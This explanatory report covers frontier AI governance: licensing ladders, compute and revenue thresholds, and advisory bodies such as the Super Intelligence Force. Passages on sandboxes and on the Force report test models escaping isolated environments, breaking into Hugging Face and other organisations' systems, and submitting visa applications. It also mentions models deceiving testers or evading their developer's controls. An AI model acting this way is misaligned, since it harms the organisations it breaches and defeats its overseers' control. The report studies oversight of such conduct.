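# How governments oversee frontier AI through committees, staged licences and regulatory sandboxes

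## Licences, sandboxes and advisory bodies explained

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering questions about chemistry, so a system that only recommends videos does not qualify. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 may be unremarkable now. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, and governments are still working out how to oversee them. The United States has no single comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). State laws and executive orders, including one that President Trump signed in June 2026, cover some of what such a law would.

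### Why governments consider acting before harm occurs

Most products reach the market without anyone's permission. If a toaster catches fire, the owner can sue the maker, and the prospect of paying damages gives other makers a reason to be careful. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants AI to work in much the same way. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, covered in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he argued for the principle "if you break it, you pay for it". He also outlined a bill that would make companies liable for recklessly designed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). An advantage of liability is that nobody has to predict which models will be dangerous, because courts consider what has already happened.

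Some harms cannot be undone. A company cannot compensate people who have died in an epidemic, and the damages from a large enough disaster could exceed everything the company owns. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), bases its proposal on this problem and would regulate only models that could do harm so serious that remedies after the event would not suffice. It defines frontier models more narrowly than everyday usage does, as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Some co-authors preferred to define the frontier by novelty and breadth of capability, because a definition based on danger requires someone to judge the danger before knowing whether the rules apply.

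These harms can arise through misuse or loss of control. In misuse, a person uses a working model to cause harm, such as by designing a pathogen or breaking into a hospital's computers. In loss of control, the model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving the people who test it. A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October 2026 covers both and suggests where one developer would set the threshold for blocking a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to stem from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and a federal judge would have to order the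 suspension.

Anderljung and his co-authors gave three reasons why waiting is riskier with frontier models than with toasters:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and users go on finding new abilities after release. Early users of language models discovered, for example, that simply asking a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems.
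- **Deployment safety.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get round the refusals. Often the harm also depends on context that the developer cannot see: the same paragraph of persuasive copy may be an advertisement or propaganda.
- **Proliferation.** Training a model costs a great deal and running it costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can build one. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers that make up a trained model. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites.

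A court can fine someone after a leak of that kind, but it cannot get the model back. However, the argument in 2023 was largely about the future. According to the white paper, no general-purpose model at the time appeared to have capabilities as dangerous as the ones it described.

### The ladder of state control

Governments can act early with very different degrees of force. The table lists seven, from lightest to heaviest.

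| Form of control | What it involves | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | An official body makes recommendations that nobody has to follow | A health ministry's dietary guidelines |
| Voluntary commitment | A firm publicly promises to do something that no law requires | A supermarket's pledge to put less salt in its own-brand food |
| Notification | A firm must tell an authority about an event or a plan, but need not wait for an answer | An employer's report of a serious accident at work |
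| Registration | A firm must enter itself or its product in an official record and supply certain facts | A car's entry in the national vehicle register |
| Audit | An outsider checks the firm's records or practices against a standard | The yearly check of a listed company's accounts |
| Approval of a product | An authority examines one product and must agree before anyone may sell it | A new medicine |
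| Licence of a firm | An authority permits a firm to carry on an activity, sets conditions and can withdraw its permission | A bank |

The biggest increase in strictness is between audit and approval. Under notification, registration or audit, a firm can generally go ahead unless somebody stops it, whereas under approval or a licence it must wait for permission. If a regulator is slow or unsure about a model, the developer can therefore release it under a notification rule but not under an approval rule.

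A licence is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. The authority can attach conditions to it and can take it away. Approval is a decision about a particular thing. A drug company needs approval for each new medicine, whereas a licensed bank does not need its supervisor's permission for every loan. People who argue about AI often say "licence" for both, and Anderljung and colleagues point out that a licence for AI could attach either to the activity or to the entity that carries it out. A regulator that licenses developers can examine their security, staffing and internal procedures, but a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model. A regulator that approves models examines each model directly, but may learn little about the company that will go on modifying it.

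Bills before the US Congress in 2026 combine these forms in different ways. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require the two strictest. Companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute the most advanced models, and then approval for each model before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill would also permanently ban "superintelligence", AI beyond human ability, and is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Under the Frontier Act, which a bipartisan group of House members introduced in July, a new under secretary of commerce could license the independent organisations that audit AI developers, rather than the developers themselves, according to WLRN's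 *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Advisory bodies are among the lightest forms of oversight because they cannot order anyone to do anything. A committee or task force has very little influence unless a minister, regulator or legislature takes up its recommendations. Advisory bodies can also support agencies with much stronger powers. The Sanders–Casar bill, for example, would set up a board of AI experts to advise the new federal department that reviews models.

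The names of these forms are an imperfect guide to how much control a government has. The Federal Select Agent Program in the United States requires laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens to register, but it is close to a licensing scheme because they must also follow handling rules, carry out security risk assessments and submit to inspections. Voluntary arrangements can also be stricter than they look. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, warns in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that firms may sign nominally voluntary agreements for fear of undisclosed sanctions if they refuse. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the Trump administration's unpublished framework for AI models a "de facto" licensing system. Under de facto licensing, the government controls release as it would with a licence, although no law requires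 one.

### Regulatory sandboxes and isolated test environments

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. Suppose a company has invented a payment app that does not fit the existing rules for banks. The financial regulator might let it serve a few hundred real customers for six months, suspend one requirement, collect data and then decide which rules should apply to the app permanently.

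That makes a sandbox hard to place on the ladder. Notification, registration, audit, approval and licensing all impose duties on firms, whereas firms normally apply to join a sandbox, hoping for help or relief. A sandbox differs from a voluntary commitment because the regulator takes part and sets the terms, and from advice because the firm is trying out an actual product. Admission does not mean the regulator has found the product safe, since the trial is meant to test that. The firm may still need a licence or product approval when the trial ends.

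Software engineers use "sandbox" differently, to mean an isolated computer system in which they can run a program without letting it affect anything outside. The AI incidents of 2026 involved this kind of sandbox. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* recounts that OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment in July, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that its system had also accessed four other publicly available services. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside firms and got into the real systems of three organisations without authorisation. At Meta, a model hacked another company after a mistake in the test set-up gave it internet access, so "escape" describes this case less well than OpenAI's.

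These incidents are relevant to how a regulator might run a regulatory sandbox for frontier models, though they are not evidence for or against such sandboxes. In a regulatory sandbox, firms deliberately offer products to real customers, and legal limits set how many customers can take part, for how long and under which rules. A legal agreement about the scope of a trial does not keep a capable agent off the internet, so the firm would also need working technical isolation.

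### How the licensing debate began

The debate over licensing frontier AI goes back to 2023, and its founding text is the white paper by Anderljung and his co-authors. Others had already proposed the idea. The paper quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calling for a licensing regime. It also cites a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Anderljung and his co-authors added a proposal for three building blocks that such a regime would need.

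**Safety standards** set out what developers should do. Under the proposal, developers, independent experts, academics and consumer representatives would write and revise them together. The four suggested initial standards are that developers should assess each model for dangerous capabilities and controllability, have outside experts scrutinise it, base decisions about whether and how to release it on the assessed risk, and repeat the assessment when new information emerges.

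**Visibility for regulators** means that officials can find out what developers are building. Companies might disclose information voluntarily or under a legal duty, auditors might inspect them, and the law might protect employees who report dangers. But a regulator that collects sensitive details about models becomes a target for spies and thieves, so the paper recommends that regulators collect only what they clearly need.

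**Compliance mechanisms** give developers a reason to follow the standards. The mildest is voluntary certification, which the authors thought would probably not be enough. A stronger one is a supervisory authority that can investigate, publicly name offenders, impose fines and bar a company from the market. The strongest is a licence, which lets regulators act before a breach instead of penalising it afterwards.

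The paper discussed a licence to deploy a model widely and, possibly, another to develop it. The development licence is the more unusual idea. The paper defended it on the grounds that thieves can steal a model before release and that companies use models internally long before the public sees them. It also cited precedents. The United States, for example, requires a special certificate for test flights of experimental aircraft, on the reasoning that research with them is already risky.

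The white paper is more cautious about licensing than its reputation might suggest. It supports licences only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and it says that licensing the systems of 2023 might be excessive. It warns that licences could concentrate power in the few companies that hold them, that governments could abuse the power to withhold them, and that companies might move abroad. It also warns of regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it regulates, and which is more likely when only those firms understand the technology. Readers had some reason to raise the same concern about the paper itself, because some of its co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a short summary by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager under the same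 title, acknowledges these ties and calls suspicion about them healthy.

Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, put a concrete outline for licensing before Congress on 7 September 2023, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The text from Blumenthal's office would require companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. People harmed by AI would be able to sue.

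Congress did not enact the framework. Two years later the same senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which moved the emphasis from licensing companies towards approving products. The bill would set up an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) explains that developers would not be able to put an advanced system on the market until it met the programme's safety criteria.

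### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

All of these schemes have to cope with a technology that changes while officials are still writing the rules. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, says technology moves faster than its governance and regulation, which he calls the pacing problem. The phrase was already the subtitle of a book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), and it applies to many technologies besides AI.

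The pacing problem is about speed, so a fast enough legislature could in principle solve it. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a difficulty that speed alone would not remove. While a technology is young, society can still change it easily but knows too little about its effects to say what needs changing. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his book on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Cars are an example. In 1900 a city could have planned around some other form of transport, but hardly anyone foresaw smog and traffic jams. By 1960 these problems were well known, but the roads and suburbs had already been built.

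Frontier AI fits the pattern. Rules written early may lock in the wrong requirements, a danger that Anderljung and colleagues call ossification. Cars took decades to reach the late stage, when control has become difficult, but an AI model can reach it within days, as the LLaMA leak showed.

Collingridge proposed remedies that do not depend on better forecasting. He recommended keeping several technical options open so that society never depends on just one, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and favouring decisions that are easy to reverse if they prove mistaken, a quality he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his argument. The remedies are the useful part for a regulator. A regulatory sandbox lets regulators learn about a product while it still has few users. With a staged licence,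 an authority can refuse the next stage without undoing the last one. Anderljung and colleagues similarly argue that developers should keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw a released model at short notice, for example by withholding its weights until publishing them appears safe.

All of this assumes a regulator that can understand what it learns and act on it in time. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) noted that machine learning expertise is mostly found in industry and universities, and thought speed might be the most important attribute for a body that licenses AI.

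## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A regulator with few engineers cannot watch everyone who trains a neural network, so legislators have to decide in advance whom it should watch. They do this with a trigger, a fact about a model or company that makes the rules apply. The laws and proposals of 2026 use four kinds of trigger: how much computation was used to train a model, how big the company is, what the model can do, and how much frontier work the developer does overall.

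AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the text of the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department should favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. These are sensible tests for any trigger, but each of the four kinds does poorly on at least one.

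### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer, and not a speed. The developer does the counting, and a rule of thumb gives a good first estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of words that make up the training data). The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

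Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under 10^25, the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". With 200 billion parameters and the same data, the total is 1.8 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold but less than a fifth of the 10^26 that American laws use. A developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the American threshold on the same data.

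The formula covers only the main training run, but developers then train the model further, including through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and learns from scores on its attempts. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite industry observers who put this later stage at 10 to 20 per cent of total training compute. At 20 per cent, the total for the 100-billion-parameter model rises to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold.

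A company near a threshold therefore needs to know exactly what counts. Training runs often crash and restart from an earlier point, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work should count twice. They also ask whether to count experimental techniques that use a lot of compute but improve nothing. Lawmakers can answer such questions, but they have to do so precisely, and their answers may vary from state to state.

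In the EU, a provider whose model crosses the threshold can use evidence about the model's capabilities to contest the presumption that it poses systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, under the article reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

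### Company size

A size test is based on money, usually annual revenue as calculated by the company's accountants. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York first defined its large developers by compute, then switched to California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, however large they are.

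The $500 million revenue threshold is simple and an auditor can check it, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A young laboratory that raised several billion dollars from investors and trained an enormous model, but sold nothing, would owe only the lighter duties. The threshold also takes effect with a delay, so a developer whose revenue passes $500 million in March does not become "large" until the following January.

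The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would classify developers by their revenue over the previous 36 months, recalculated every month, and by their spending on AI development. A developer would have to meet both tests to fall into the upper tiers, so a laboratory with no sales would escape them however much it spent.

### The triggers compared

The table compares the main triggers for coverage. The American entries draw on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The EU's lower threshold comes from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

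| Regime | Model test | Company test | How the trigger can change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP for basic duties; above 10^25, presumed systemic risk | None | Commission can designate smaller models; providers can contest the presumption | In force |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million a year brings heavier duties | A state department recommends changes every year; legislators decide | In force since January 2026 |
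| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | A state office can recommend changes in yearly reports from 2028 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | A state agency can recommend changes in yearly reports from 2029 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months. Large: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | An under secretary of commerce can raise the thresholds but not lower them | Bill |
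| US executive order | Classified test of cyber capabilities | None | The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify | Voluntary |

The three state laws are close copies of one another. All of them count the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. They differ mainly in the duties they impose; for example, only Illinois requires outside audits. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

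A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers many more models than one of 10^26. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute behind notable models, listed three models above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU's top tier covers about six times as many models as the American laws.

### Measured capability and the classified benchmark

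Legislators worry about what a model can do, and compute and revenue are proxies for that. A capability trigger tests capabilities directly. The EU's AI Act contains one in principle, since a model with "high impact capabilities" counts as a systemic risk even if nobody has calculated its training compute.

The US order uses only a capability test. It told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the deadline as 1 August 2026. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. A developer that takes part can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The benchmark covers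 only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

The drawback of any capability trigger is that a model can't be tested until it exists, and by then the developer has spent most of the money. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities are hardest to pin down during training, when some of the worst problems might emerge. They also argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the rules, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Government-run testing reduces that problem, but only for developers that submit their models, which the order does not require.

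Secrecy makes the timing worse, because developers cannot run a classified benchmark themselves and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". Morrison Foerster advises developers to assess whether their current or planned models might fall within scope, but this is hard without knowing the questions or the pass mark. The benchmark is kept secret because a published hacking test could show adversaries what the NSA is worried about, and developers could train their models to score well or badly on it.

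The public loses more, because outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible, whether officials apply it equally to rival companies, or whether a model already on sale exceeds it. They also cannot see why some organisations get early access to a powerful model and others do not. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing these trusted partners.

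All this is tolerable in a voluntary programme, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. The same benchmark would be much harder to defend as legal grounds for refusing a licence, because the company could not see the test its model had failed.

### Do compute thresholds still work?

Critics of compute thresholds argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, partly because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. A threshold fixed in law does not adjust for these gains. As an illustration, if better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2027, far below the American threshold.

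Cheaper hardware creates the opposite problem, because more companies can afford to train models that exceed the threshold but are no longer near the frontier. Critics raised this against SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and its sponsors responded by adding a requirement that the training compute cost at least $100 million. A fixed threshold can thus miss dangerous new models while covering harmless old ones. The FRONTIER Act addresses only the second problem. It directs the under secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold, but allows the under secretary only to raise it.

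Some of the computation that affects a model's performance now happens after training, when somebody uses the model. Training thresholds don't count this inference compute. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before answering and does better on many tasks when it has longer to do so. Ball and Ramakrishnan emphasize a smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They cite a Microsoft paper that put it at about 100 billion parameters, but warn that the figure may be wrong. If the figure is right, and if OpenAI used 15 trillion training tokens, o1-mini is the first model in the worked example above, which falls below even the EU's threshold before counting later training. A developer can also run dozens of small models on one task at the same time, and no statute in the table counts their combined compute.

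Developers can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it gains some of the larger model's ability without repeating all of its training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A larger model with 5 trillion parameters generated 2 trillion of those tokens. Generating each token takes only two operations per parameter, so this used another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting it brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the American threshold, while leaving it out keeps the new model under. The state definitions mention fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not the generation of training data.

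An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, probably because of the alarm over the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025. CSIS thinks legislators dropped the tier because other techniques might produce small, powerful models that it would not cover.

Anthropic's Mythos model, which reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. But a month after its restricted launch in April 2026, Mythos was not among the three models that Epoch listed above the 10^26 compute threshold. It may still have used that much compute, because Epoch's figures are estimates and developers may not publish enough information to make one. Outsiders can therefore struggle to tell which models a compute threshold covers.

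### Why compute thresholds survive

Defenders of compute thresholds first point to timing. A developer chooses the number of parameters and the amount of data before it books the chips, so it knows roughly where the model will fall relative to a threshold before training starts, which no capability test can tell it. A regulator that hears about a training run in advance can ask for security measures to protect the model from theft during training, whereas a test of the finished model comes too late for that.

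Compute is also easy to check for anyone with access to the records, because it can be calculated a second way, by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the fraction of that speed it actually achieves, and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 per cent of it for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. An inspector could compare that figure with the developer's own estimate and with its electricity or cloud bills, without anyone having to agree on what counts as a dangerous ability.

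The check is harder when a model is close to a compute threshold. The result then depends on the disputed items, and companies have a reason to keep their training just below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond with burdensome investigations. These problems matter little for a model at 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Most supporters of SB 1047 used 10^26 as a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4, and never claimed that models become dangerous at that point. A compute threshold is most defensible when used this way, as an easily applied filter for choosing which models a regulator should examine more closely. The EU's design suits this use best because the Commission can correct errors whether the threshold covers too many models or too few. In the three states, correcting an error at the threshold requires new legislation.

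### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the few large companies that do frontier work instead of basing coverage on models. They count five to ten such companies in the United States. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

The paper's sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. The paper gives this figure only as an illustration. A company measures the spending from its own accounts, and because planned spending counts, it can know at the start of a year that the rules apply. The FRONTIER Act's spending tests are similar, but they apply only to developers that have already started training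 a model above the compute threshold.

The argument for the change is that rules applied to one model at a time would miss many of the dangers. A spy might steal an algorithm that lets a rival state build its own powerful models. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep a laboratory safe, or executives might quietly abolish an internal check. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other is weaker but has learned unpublished details about biological weapons.

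Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks rather than drug makers. A drug maker's actions don't usually make a pill riskier after it ships, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. AI developers likewise keep modifying and monitoring their models after release. A rule that covers companies rather than models also avoids having to define a "new" model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and report major decisions in between.

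Companies might try to avoid coverage by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Regulators can manage this risk because banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that such a split would be easy to notice.

Proliferation is a much stronger objection. If models well behind the frontier become able to help someone make a biological weapon, the dangerous developer may be one that spends $20 million a year, far below a $1 billion trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still pose risks of their own and need rules, but they admit they have no very good answer for the smaller ones.

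The admission matters because efficiency gains and distillation, which make compute thresholds less reliable, would also put dangerous abilities within reach of small firms. Replacing compute thresholds with spending thresholds gives a regulator a better view of large companies but not of small ones. Of the regimes in the table, only the EU's could cover a small developer against its will, by designating its model. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

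## Advisory committees and task forces

A government that has not decided whom to regulate can ask a committee for advice, which costs little and does not commit it to any policy. The committee's influence depends on which questions it has to answer, who appoints its members, what confidential information they can see, what they produce, and whether anyone has to respond. The panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new medicines are a useful benchmark. Outside experts read the company's trial data, discuss it in public and usually vote on a specific question, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA can overrule them, but the public can see when it does.

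### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The Force deals with ordinary AI as well as the beyond-human kind that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban, because Trump had just told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

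El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted that the initial announcement set no timeline and did not indicate what authority the group would have. The charter, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, is more specific. It requires the Force to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. It also proposes that the Force examine whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report* frames the question more broadly as how much responsibility the federal government should have for the technology.

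The Force has 120 days to deliver its report. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that this period began when the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which makes the report due on about 12 February 2027. Counting from the announcement, it would be due on 1 February.

Trump picked the leaders himself. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the chair. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. None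 of the four leaders made a career in AI research, judging by the biographies in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, Michael was Uber's chief business officer, and Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

The Force therefore needs technical advice from elsewhere. At its first meeting, it agreed to commission a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection; biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses); and "model control and accountability", the area closest to the worry about losing control of a model.

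### What the Force can find out

The Force should be able to obtain government secrets more easily than most advisory bodies can, since its chair oversees the intelligence agencies, but companies' secrets are harder to obtain. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department had not processed any of the applications, and an official said nobody had compromised its systems. But the government learned that an AI model had submitted the applications only because Anthropic reported it.

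The Force's leaders responded in a statement that reporting and repairing such incidents is "not optional" for any AI company. They did not explain how they would enforce this or what the penalties would be, as Curi and colleagues note. The charter includes the question of whether companies should have a legal duty to report, which suggests that no general federal duty exists yet. Clayton later cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). Michael is to build a system for companies to send early warnings, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

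The public has weaker rights to information than the Force does. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires most committees that advise the president to hold open meetings, publish their records and balance their membership, but it exempts those made up entirely of federal officials. The Force has two outside participants, the former AI czar David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. In 2005 a federal appeals court, ruling on Vice President Cheney's energy task force, held that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. If Sacks and Rice have neither, the Force can probably meet companies in private and publish only what it chooses. The science council has traditionally worked under the Act, so the public has a better chance of seeing its study.

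### What the Force has produced so far

By early December 2026 neither the Force nor the council had published its report. The Force's most recent known work was a 3 December meeting with the accord's signatories, where they set dates for carrying out some of their promises, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

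CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that the Force's leaders answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Published accounts of the charter include no requirement that Trump or Wiles release the Force's report or reply to it. The report could therefore be ignored, whereas an FDA panel's advice at least arrives when the agency has a decision to make about a particular drug.

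Its leaders, however, run agencies that can act without waiting for a report. Ferguson's FTC can investigate companies and take them to court. The Justice Department, which prosecutes federal crimes, has set up its own AI task force, which is its main point of contact with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its other jobs, including coordinating criminal and civil cases that involve AI and writing guidance for prosecutors. On 3 December the department announced guidance that prosecutors will use to assess compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Officials highlighted controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). The guidance may affect how prosecutors treat a company, so company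 lawyers have more reason to read it than most committee reports. Prosecutors would have this power without the Force, though, because it belongs to the Justice Department.

### Panels in the EU, the UN and Britain

Other governments have set up their advisory bodies differently. The table compares the Force with the UN's scientific panel, Britain's former AI Council and two bodies under the EU's AI Act.

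| Body | Members | Who chooses them | Access to companies' information | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Super Intelligence Force | Senior officials, with two outside participants | The president | Demands reports, but has cited no penalty for refusal | Nobody, as far as is known |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | The European Commission | Can ask the Commission to demand it | The Commission may act on an alert |
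| EU AI Board | One representative of each member state | National governments | No power of its own to demand it | Nobody is bound by its opinions |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | None | Nobody |
| UK AI Council (2019–2023) | People from business, universities and the public sector | Ministers | None | Nobody |

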